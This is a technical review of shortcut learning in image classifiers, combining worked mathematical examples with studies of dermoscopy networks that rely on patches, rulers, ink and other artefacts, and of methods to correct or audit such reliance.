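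In a further test with only reversed colours and no digit, the standard and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The decoupled network had also learned the shape, and it was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless as long as the reader also learns chess.

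Starvation explains the experiments with a perfect cue well, because once the network can classify every image by colour or digit, no training image requires it to learn the harder feature. It explains the results with Shah and colleagues' stripes less well. The simple coordinate fails on 5% of those points, and the errors on them should have kept driving training until the network learned a stripe. Yet the networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training points and stayed near 95% on new ones. They had apparently fitted the exceptions individually, which also removed those errors.

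### Slow convergence and cheap exceptions

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that the usual explanations rely on tasks that are too hard, with a core feature that is either unreliable or complicated. In their own tasks, the core feature always predicts the correct label and needs only a straight boundary. The worked regression is one case of their simplest task. They find two separate causes of failure.

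One cause is *statistical skew*, meaning that the majority group is larger. Early in training, its size pushes the model towards the cue, and gradient descent undoes this very slowly. In the worked regression, the cue's weight settles at $\ln(19)/8 \approx 0.37$, while the core weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The relative influence of the cue therefore shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. With steps of size 0.1, the cue's contribution to the score takes more than 50 million steps to fall to a tenth of the core feature's. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of this form, which loosen as the cue's correlation with the label rises.

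They isolated this effect in real networks by making two copies of a set of images, one in which a planted cue agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates add no new points for a boundary to separate, so only the counts changed. Networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the cue, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

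The other cause is *geometric skew*, which does not go away with longer training. Fitting more images with the core features alone takes a longer weight vector, probably because a larger set contains more awkward cases. Nagarajan and colleagues observe this in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and take it as given. A few minority images are therefore cheap to fit. The maximum-margin solution can use the cue for the majority and spend a little extra weight on the exceptions. Let $r$ be the length of the shortest core-only vector that fits the minority, divided by the length of the shortest one that fits all images. For a cue with values $+1$ and $-1$, they show that

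$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the cue's weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the cue lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 becomes an error. If $r = 1$, the upper bound on the cue's weight is zero, so the cue has no effect.

The worked regression has no geometric skew, but a small addition creates a similar effect. Suppose each of 1,000 training images, 50 of them in the minority, has a private detail, a feature with value $\sqrt{1000}$ in that image and zero in all others. Random variation across a thousand pixels would play much the same role in a photograph. The shortest weight vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1 now has $w_c \approx 0.19$ and $w_s \approx 0.17$, plus small weights on the private details. Its squared length is 0.19, compared with 1 for using the core feature alone. The model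 classifies every training image correctly, but new minority images have a margin of $0.19 - 4 \times 0.17 \approx -0.49$, so it gets all of them wrong, and further training will not change this.

The two skews need different fixes. Showing the minority images more often removes the statistical skew, but repeating them does not change the maximum-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore doubt that a single method can fix every failure. Even perfectly balanced groups may not be enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) presents evidence that a model can do worse on a group merely because that group's images are more complex for it, with no obvious shortcut present.

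### Is the loss function to blame?

Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the cross-entropy loss and its bias towards the maximum margin. They also use a linear task with a perfect core feature and a stronger, imperfect cue. Their trained model uses the cue for the examples where it works and overfits the others. The training loss falls to around $10^{-9}$, so incomplete training does not explain the result. When the cue reverses, the model's accuracy falls below 50%.

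Their result seems to contradict the worked regression, where the maximum-margin solution is the good one. But in the regression, only the core feature can fit the exceptions. A preference for large margins does harm when a network can instead use the private details to fit the exceptions with a larger margin.

It is less clear how much of this is specific to cross-entropy. If the original regression instead uses squared error, which penalises the distance of each margin from 1, the only solution with zero error is $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 0$. Training approaches it exponentially fast, so the slow convergence disappears. But with the private details added, squared error gives exactly the same weights as maximum margin, and the same failure on new minority images. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of simplicity bias for a network trained with hinge loss, another common penalty. Cross-entropy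 makes the problem last longer, but in these cases the problem can occur without it.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use two quantities to describe how features compete. *Predictivity* is how well a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is, roughly, how easily a network can extract the feature from the image. By varying the two independently in generated data, they found that a network can rely on a less predictive feature if it is more available. They also report that common vision networks rely on non-core features in naturalistic images more than the statistics alone would justify.

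In the worked regression, $\rho$ represents predictivity and $B$ represents availability, and the initial pull of the cue is $\tfrac12(2\rho-1)B$. These terms cover cases that counting straight pieces does not, such as this regression, where both features are equally simple and differ only in size. However, availability has to be measured for each network and dataset, because inferring it from the feature that the network ended up using would make the explanation circular.

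Hermann and colleagues' theory predicts that the bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block, but not in a linear model. The worked regression agrees with this only after long training, because a linear model can also depend heavily on the cue earlier in training.

### What theory from 2025 and 2026 adds

More recent work questions whether the two quantities are separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a description of how very wide networks change during training. The paper identifies shortcut features with the kernel's top eigenfunctions, which are the patterns such a network fits fastest. It also reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises when its correlation with the true label rises.

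The worked regression shows how this can happen. Under squared error, a model learns along two directions, at rates given by the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4(2\rho-1) \\ 4(2\rho-1) & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the rates are 16 and 1. At $\rho = 0.95$ they are 16.8 and 0.18, and the fast direction consists mostly of the cue. A stronger correlation thus increases the ratio of the two rates from 16 to about 93, although the cue is no larger.

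Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, start at the other end, with a trained network. They look at the numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer. Let $S$ measure how strongly the final layer responds to the average difference between backgrounds within a class, and $C$ how strongly it responds to the average difference between classes on the same background. In the usual case, where the minority does worst, their theorem gives

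$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $S = C$, the error is 50%. If $S = 1$ and $C = 3$, it is about 16%. The formula connects reliance on the cue to the error it causes, but it does not explain why training produces a large $S$, so it complements the other theories instead of competing with them.

They turned the formula into a training penalty and tested it on coloured digits with a correlation of 80%. Worst-group accuracy was 30.9% with standard training and 73.6% with their method. An existing method that concentrates training on the worst group already reached 73.1%, so most of the gain does not depend on the penalty. Both methods need someone to label the cue in the training images, which is easy when the experimenter added the cue.

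## Attempts to make ISIC classifiers ignore the patches

The patches are convenient for testing fixes for spurious correlations, because people can easily spot and outline them and they have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers have mainly tried either adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the network relies on a patch or removing the patches from the training images.

### Penalising the explanation

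Standard training scores only the network's answers. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed scoring an explanation of each answer as well. Rieger and colleagues write the general form as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), y)}_{\text{prediction error}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X)}_{\text{explanation error}}.$$

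Here $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is an estimate of how much the network relies on some part of the image, $\text{expl}_X$ is how much a person thinks it should, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the skin images, the target $\text{expl}_X$ is zero on the patch and isn't set for the rest of the image, so the network can use anything it finds there.

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as the explanation, and their method is known as RRR, after "right for the right reasons". If $m_j$ is 1 for pixels in the patch and 0 elsewhere, the explanation error for one image is

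$$\sum_j \left(m_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

In the worked regression on a core and a spurious feature, the gradient with respect to the spurious feature is $w_s$. The penalty is therefore $\lambda w_s^2$, which pushes $w_s$ towards zero.

In a deep network, the gradient penalty can be zero while the network still relies on the patch. Suppose $p$ is how visible a patch is, and the training images contain only $p = 0$ (no patch) and $p = 1$ (a full patch). If the network's output includes the term $3p^2 - 2p^3$, the slope of that term is $6p(1-p)$, which is zero at both values. Yet adding a full patch changes the output by 1. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove a related result for a simple regression model. A gradient penalty at the training points makes the model ignore the cue elsewhere only if the model is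 also very smooth, and enforcing that much smoothness can weaken its use of the core features too.

Rieger and colleagues replace the gradient with *contextual decomposition*, and call the result CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization). The method splits the network's output into a part $\beta$ due to the patch and a part $\gamma$ due to everything else, and then penalises the size of $\beta$. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for carrying the two parts through each layer. A layer's weights multiply each part separately, and its constant term is divided in proportion to the sizes of the results. At a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, the rule is

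$$\beta' = \max(0, \beta), \qquad \gamma' = \max(0, \beta + \gamma) - \max(0, \beta).$$

If a unit receives 3 from the patch and −4 from the lesion, the total is −1, so the unit's output and gradient are both zero. RRR therefore does not penalise this unit. Contextual decomposition gives $\beta' = 3$ and $\gamma' = -3$, so CDEP does penalise it. This difference could matter for melanomas, because a different lesion might not cancel the patch's contribution.

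CDEP also avoids computing the gradient of a gradient, which RRR requires during training, because contextual decomposition needs only the ordinary forward calculation. Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP therefore uses much less memory. On a small digit task, however, they measured CDEP using more memory than RRR (0.068 GB against 0.046 GB) and taking longer per pass through the data (17.1 seconds against 11.2). The savings appear when most of the network is frozen, as it was in their skin experiment.

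### What the penalties achieved

Rieger and colleagues found the patches with SLIC, an algorithm that divides an image into segments of similar colour. A patch usually forms its own segment, so they kept the segments whose average colour was far from a typical "caucasian skin tone". This rule suits the collection, but on darker skin it might mark the skin as a patch.

They trained the final layers of VGG16, the same setup that Nauta and colleagues later copied, and reported these AUCs:

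| Training | All test images | Test images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Standard, patch images left out | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| CDEP | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| RRR | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On images without patches, CDEP gains 0.02 over standard training, and deleting the affected training images gains 0.01. These are rounded averages over three runs, so the true difference between CDEP and deletion could be very small. Deletion does well given that it discards over 40% of the training images.

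The deletion row is also informative about the gap between the two test sets. With standard training the gap is 0.06, and without any patches in training it is still 0.05. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, count patches in 48% of the benign images in this version of the data. The AUC on patch images alone, for the network trained without them, is therefore about

$$\frac{0.93 - 0.52 \times 0.88}{0.48} \approx 0.98,$$

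give or take 0.02 for rounding. This network could not have learned from the skin data that patches go with benign moles, yet it ranks nearly every mole with a patch below nearly every cancer. Most of the gap probably comes from easier moles and other features of the children's study. Some of it may still come from the patches, since networks without any skin training also react to them.

Neither column tests the dangerous case of a malignant lesion with a patch. Rieger and colleagues showed saliency maps in which the CDEP network gives the patches less importance, but they did not paste patches next to cancers to see whether the predictions changed.

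RRR's poor result should also be treated with caution, because memory limits meant that Rieger and colleagues had to train it on 16 images at a time with a very low learning rate and could not try many other settings. They conclude that penalising gradients impedes learning. When Heo and colleagues later compared RRR with CDEP on the same skin data with a smaller network, the worst-group accuracies were almost equal, at 60.2% and 60.9%.

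The digit experiments show more clearly when each penalty helps. In one task, a grey square in a random corner indicates the digit. Standard training reached 60.1% accuracy on the test images, CDEP 97.2% and RRR 99.0%. In the coloured-digit task, the colour covers the same pixels as the shape, so outlining a region cannot separate them. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, while RRR left it at 0.2%.

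### Painting over the patches before training

Nauta and colleagues used inpainting first to measure the effect of the patches and then to try to correct it. They painted skin over every patch in the training images and trained the same kind of network on the result. Since the method changes only the data, it works with any type of classifier.

| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
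|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, without patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, with patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, unedited | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The rise from 0.788 to 0.993 means that removing the patch now hardly affects the answers on benign moles. But the classifier still does far worse on the other benign moles, and the difference between the two groups has grown from 0.251 to 0.407. Every painted training image is benign, so anything else these images share, including the camera, the children's skin and the paint itself, still predicts the label perfectly. The original classifier could fit these images largely by using the patch. Without the patch, training more strongly favored learning the other cues.

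Nauta and colleagues considered whether the paint had become a new spurious feature, and found little evidence for it. But when they placed paint randomly, sensitivity fell by 0.032 in the original classifier and by 0.075 in the retrained one, while specificity rose by 0.022 and 0.046 respectively. Some of this difference could come from predictions that happened to lie closer to the threshold, but it is what one would expect if the network had learned to associate paint with benign moles. If the problem arises, they suggest painting random areas in other training images as well.

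The result on malignant images is harder to explain. The retrained classifier's skin training images contained no intact patches, but pasting in a patch still makes it miss about 39% of the cancers it had recognised, compared with 78% for the original classifier.

Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network's output is unreliable because the patches are now unfamiliar objects. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the predicted probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of the images, since unreliable predictions might have risen about as often. Another possible explanation is that some of the widened outlines still missed the edge of a patch, which would have left a coloured rim in the training images, and only in benign ones. Nobody has tested this explanation.

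A pasted patch lowered the retrained classifier's probability by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.466 for the original classifier. Many of the resulting predictions lie close to the cut-off of 0.4, so a lower cut-off would catch some of these cancers but also cause more false alarms.

### Training on altered patches

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, removing them from training is the wrong approach. Heo and colleagues keep them and vary their appearance, so that the network learns to give the same answer whatever the patch looks like. They add a second loss term, computed on an altered copy of each image:

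$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big).$$

The mask $m$ restricts the change $\epsilon$ to the patch, and $\kappa$ limits how much any pixel can change. Finding the worst possible change exactly is too hard, so the team tried three approximations. One averages over random noise, another searches for a harmful change step by step, and a third calculates bounds on the effect of any allowed change.

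Random noise is weak when the cue covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label, and a single relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes, the relevant feature has a weight of

$$\frac{K}{K + D}.$$

With $K = 10$, this is 0.5 for ten irrelevant features but about 0.01 for a thousand, and a patch can easily cover a thousand pixels.

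For the skin images, the team trained a small convolutional network and reported accuracy for each group. The last column below is the average of the two groups without patches:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| RRR | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
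| Random changes | 62.3% | 97.8% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Searched changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Bounded changes | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Searched changes and RRR | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Heo and colleagues emphasise worst-group accuracy, which rises from 55.9% with standard training to 67.5% with the combined method in the last row. That is a large gain, but every method misses more cancers than standard training does. With CDEP, the share of missed cancers rises from about 20% to 38%. For most methods the average in the last column barely changes, because the drop in false alarms is largely offset by the rise in missed cancers. Raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant could do much the same without retraining. Only the combined method improves the average by more than a point, and it still misses about 30% of the cancers.

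Worst-group accuracy is also a poor guide here because it leaves out malignant lesions with patches. Heo and colleagues did not create such images, so their figures do not measure how much any of these methods would help classify them.

### Repairs that need fewer outlines

Bekkemoen and Langseth's method starts with a trained network. A person looks at its saliency maps for some training images and outlines the irrelevant regions. Further training then pushes the network's activity in those regions towards zero. They marked patches in only 292 images, or 1.5% of the training set. After one further pass through the data, the share of importance that one saliency method, Grad-CAM, placed on the patches fell from 22% to 7%.

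The effect on diagnosis resembles that in Heo and colleagues' table. On images without patches, sensitivity fell from 0.904 to 0.798, which means about 12 more missed cancers among the roughly 114 malignant images in the test set. Specificity rose from about 0.50 to 0.64, calculated from the reported balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). The saliency maps improved a great deal, but whether the classifier improved depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

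A more recent method, from *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), edits a trained network directly. It needs pairs of images, one with a patch and one in which someone has covered the patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture. The method treats a layer as a memory that turns an input pattern, the key $k$, into an output pattern, the value $v = Wk$. It then changes the weights so that the key from the image with the patch produces the value from the cleaned copy:

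$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

Here $k^*$ is the key to be redirected, $C$ summarises the keys the layer already handles, and $\Lambda$ is the vector the method solves for. Using $C^{-1}$ limits how much the edit disturbs other keys. The method chooses the layer by estimating how much each one contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two images, and it repeats this choice as the network changes.

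With ten cleaned images, the edit reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 62.5% on images with patches and from 61.5% to 61.0% on images without them. This shrank the gap from 26 points to 1.5, while ordinary further training on ten cleaned images left a gap of 21 points. All the reported accuracies are multiples of half a point, which would fit test sets of about 200 images, so the remaining gap may amount to only three images.

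A gap near zero may not be the right target, though, since the moles with patches seem easier even without the patch. If the two sets contain different moles, closing the gap could mean the edit also removed useful information. Pasting patches next to melanomas would test more directly whether the edit worked.

### What each method has to know

The repairs differ a lot in how much information about the patches someone has to supply:

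| Repair | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Leaving images out | A yes or no for each training image |
| RRR, CDEP and altered patches | An outline of every patch in the training images |
| Painting over patches | The same outlines, and a network that can paint skin |
| Feedback after training | Outlines in 292 images |
| Editing a layer | Ten images with cleaned copies |

All of these methods require someone to have noticed the patches and decided that they are irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model. For example, penalizing a model for using an informative part of the lesion would make its diagnoses worse. Every method except leaving images out also requires a way to separate the cue from the rest of the image, which is much harder for a cue like the camera than for a patch.

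## Rulers, ink marks and other artefacts in skin images

Doctors sometimes mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple dye, so that the surgeon can find it later. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared three sets of images, each showing 130 melanocytic lesions (a category that includes both ordinary moles and melanomas), one without ink, one with ink, and one cropped.

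The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, meaning it classified more harmless moles as cancer, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), a news report on the study. A network that judged only the lesion would have given about the same answers for all three sets.

The coloured patches have the opposite effect and can lead a network to miss a cancer. A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, but the ink is more likely to cause trouble in practice, because the problem arises whenever someone marks a mole before photographing it. A network that responds to the ink is also partly repeating the suspicion of the doctor who drew the mark, so it is less useful as a second opinion.

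Doctors mark the lesions they intend to remove, so the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma. Or it may mistake purple pigment for a feature of the lesion. Testing a finished product cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Rulers and dark corners

Dermatologists also place rulers beside lesions to measure them. Rieger and colleagues roughly counted rulers in 13% of the malignant ISIC images and 5% of the benign ones. If 11.5% of all images are malignant, as in Nauta and colleagues' data, the share among images with a ruler is

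$$\frac{0.115 \times 0.13}{0.115 \times 0.13 + 0.885 \times 0.05} \approx 0.25.$$

The presence of a ruler therefore more than doubles the odds that an image is malignant, but most malignant images don't have one. As a test for cancer, the ruler has a sensitivity of 0.13 and a specificity of 0.95. The AUC of a yes-or-no cue is the average of the two, which gives 0.54. The absence of a patch, used as a test, has an AUC of about 0.73.

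Dark corners appear when the lens doesn't light the whole rectangular picture. They depend on the equipment, so they may reveal which clinic an image came from. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, found correlations with melanoma of about 0.12 for dark corners and 0.14 for rulers in their ISIC training images, but only 0.02 for ink. They also cite an analysis of the 2019 ISIC challenge in which ink particularly harmed the top-ranked models' recognition of melanoma. An artefact may therefore disturb a classifier even if it was not a very useful cue in training.

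### Classifying lesions that the network cannot see

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid the lesions in stages and trained a new network at each stage. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blacked out the inside of each lesion, leaving its outline visible. Next they covered the outline with a black box, whose dimensions still showed the lesion's size. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, hiding about 70% of each 299-by-299 image.

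Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with a different background. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of the average training image. The AUCs on ISIC were:

| What they hid | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Inside of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.727 |
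| Lesion and outline, under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| About 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The network kept nearly three fifths of its original margin above chance when most of the image was hidden. A network trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas still had an AUC of 0.715 at the last stage, so the remaining information was not confined to one collection. Entirely black images gave an AUC of 0.5, as expected.

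Bissoto and colleagues compare these results with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who saw intact lesions. The comparison is loose, because the doctors judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of pictures from the same source. In a more useful comparison within the study, networks that saw only maps of the structures dermatologists look for did worse than networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. However, the maps were fairly coarse, so this doesn't prove that the structures themselves are less informative.

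The right-hand column suggests that not all of the 0.711 comes from artefacts. In its last row, the black box should be the only thing that differs between images, yet the AUC is 0.598. The box can vary in position, and also in size, because the minimum box is too small to cover the largest lesions. In the row above, where the box fits the lesion more closely, the AUC is 0.670. Dermatologists use size because melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles, although these photographs have no common scale. The box alone could therefore account for close to half of the final network's margin above chance.

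The experiment also shows only that the surroundings contain usable information. Each network was trained on pictures with the lesion hidden, so it had only the surroundings to use. A network trained with the lesion visible might rely on them much less.

To look for the source of this information, Bissoto and colleagues marked seven artefacts by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could recognise each one easily, with AUCs between 0.853 and 0.982 on ordinary ISIC images, but the artefacts' correlations with the diagnosis were modest. The classifier might combine many weak cues or, as Bissoto and colleagues consider more likely, use differences in equipment that people cannot see.

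A rough calculation supports them. If $k$ independent cues each have an AUC of $A$ and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, their combined AUC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right).$$

For seven cues, each with the ruler's AUC of 0.54, this gives a combined AUC of about 0.60. Reaching 0.71 would take about thirty such cues. Real artefacts overlap and differ in strength, so these numbers are only a guide, but a short list of visible artefacts could easily be incomplete.

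### Trap sets

Using these artefacts raises a network's score on a random test split. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues therefore built *trap sets*, dividing the images so that the artefacts' correlations with the diagnosis were stronger than usual in the training set and reversed in the test set. A network that relies on rulers does badly on the test set because rulers accompany the opposite diagnosis there.

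They used the trap sets to test a debiasing method called Learning Not to Learn, which trains small additional classifiers to recognise each artefact from the network's internal features. The method reverses the sign of these classifiers' error signal before passing it back to the main network, so the main network learns features from which the artefacts are harder to recognise.

For ResNet18, the method raised the AUC on the trap test from 0.447, slightly worse than chance, to 0.514, about chance. Averaging the background achieved 0.624 with the same network but did little for Inception-v4. The paper reports the largest gain from debiasing on ordinary clinical photographs from the Atlas, where the AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.701, but that comparison also changes the network from Inception-v4 to ResNet152. With ResNet18 before and after, the gain was only 0.024.

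The 2022 study made the strength of the trap adjustable. At full strength, the correlations with melanoma were:

| Artefact | Ordinary training set | Trap training set | Trap test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Rulers | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel borders | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
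| Patches | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The trap doesn't work for patches, whose correlation with malignancy is negative in both sets and stronger in the test set. This is probably because malignant images with patches are missing, and sorting can't add them. A network therefore still scores better on this test if it treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion.

Standard training reached an AUC of 0.58 on this test. Bissoto and colleagues then grouped the training images by diagnosis and combination of artefacts, which produced more than 90 non-empty groups. They trained with *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and the AUC rose to 0.68. They also replaced the background of the test images with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, a procedure called NoiseCrop. With both methods, the AUC reached 0.74.

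Most of that gain was available without changing the training. The network with standard training scored above 0.72 when NoiseCrop was applied to its test images, so it had learned useful features of the lesion as well as the artefacts. In contrast, networks trained on the joined digits and photographs seemed to ignore the harder half completely. The artefacts in skin images are imperfect cues, so learning about the lesion could still reduce the network's training error.

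The repairs transferred poorly to four outside collections. Group DRO alone helped on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images, and the full procedure helped on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs. Of the other two collections, group DRO helped on the clinical photographs only when the training data were strongly biased, and it did not help on the dermoscopic images. TheAI training images also contained the dark corners found in PH2 and the ink marks found in PAD-UFES-20. The networks had apparently learned to ignore the listed artefacts rather than to rely on the lesion in general.

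NoiseCrop performed poorly on every outside collection except PAD-UFES-20. The noise itself may cause problems in unfamiliar images, but Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the background was supplying other, unlisted cues. If so, the higher scores without NoiseCrop are too optimistic.

### Auditing the data before training

Trap sets require someone to choose which attributes to test. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a method for ranking attributes before anyone trains a diagnostic model (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). It gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and *detectability* measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute with high scores on both is a possible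 shortcut.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, here in bits. With 11.5% malignant images, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.515 bits. On Rieger and colleagues' counts, knowing whether there is a ruler removes about 0.007 bits. Knowing whether there is a patch removes about 0.095 bits in Nauta and colleagues' data, or roughly fourteen times as much. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and the number of categories, so these figures are not directly comparable with its scores.

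Detectability requires more care to measure, because a network can guess an attribute that is common in malignant images by recognising cancer, even if the attribute leaves no trace in the picture. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They randomly labelled images as having an imaginary artefact, giving the label more often to malignant ones, and networks predicted it well above chance. Measuring detectability separately among malignant and benign images solves this problem, and reduced the imaginary artefact's measured detectability to about zero.

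They also tested changes in image quality by compressing some training images, more often those of malignant lesions, and reversing that link in the test images. As the link in training grew stronger, the diagnostic networks' performance fell below chance. Very light compression was undetectable and had almost no effect. For artefacts with equal utility, higher detectability generally went with a larger loss of performance, which supports using both scores.

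Pavlak and colleagues then audited HAM10000, a skin image collection from two sites. They ranked data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin tone, rulers and gentian violet ink. Data source is also a concern in chest X-rays, where models can pick up on the hospital. They left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of the ranking because these are clinically relevant.

The 2025 preprint gives these scores for ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 training images:

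| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three are probably stand-ins for the camera or clinic. They were detectable even though the team had cropped and resized every picture to the same dimensions. Other traces of the original format remained in the pixels, so giving all images the same size is not enough to remove this cue.

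Drenkow and colleagues tested how much performance a classifier could lose at different levels of utility. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied its utility, and reversed its link to the diagnosis at test time. When the mark's utility matched that of the top three attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and its link to the diagnosis was completely reversed.

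G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes, and those recorded for ISIC 2019 did not include rulers or ink. Better documentation would help, and *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* proposes a standard summary of each dataset's metadata, limitations and risks. A high score also doesn't prove that an attribute is spurious, because a core feature should score highly on both measures too. Someone who knows the medicine still has to interpret the ranking.

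### Skin tone

Skin tone can cause two different problems. If light skin is more common among the malignant images than the benign ones, a network may use skin tone as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis. A network can also fail on dark skin because it has seen too few examples, even if skin tone and diagnosis are unrelated in its data.

Suppose a training set has 980 images of light skin and 20 of dark skin, and 10% of each are malignant. The utility of skin tone is exactly zero, but the network has only two cancers on dark skin to learn from. The score of 0.000 for ISIC 2019 therefore does not show whether patients with dark skin are adequately represented.

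Dermatologists often classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a systematic review, describes types IV to VI as significantly underrepresented in the HAM10000 and ISIC datasets. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* warns that many skin cancer datasets consist mostly of types I to III, which raises the risk of wrong or delayed diagnoses for people with darker skin.

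Even measuring the imbalance is difficult. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) reports that the ISIC archive has no skin tone labels. It estimates them with an algorithm and acknowledges that the resulting labels have low accuracy. Drenkow and colleagues do list skin colour among the attributes of ISIC 2019. If those values contain similar errors, both scores for skin colour are probably too low.

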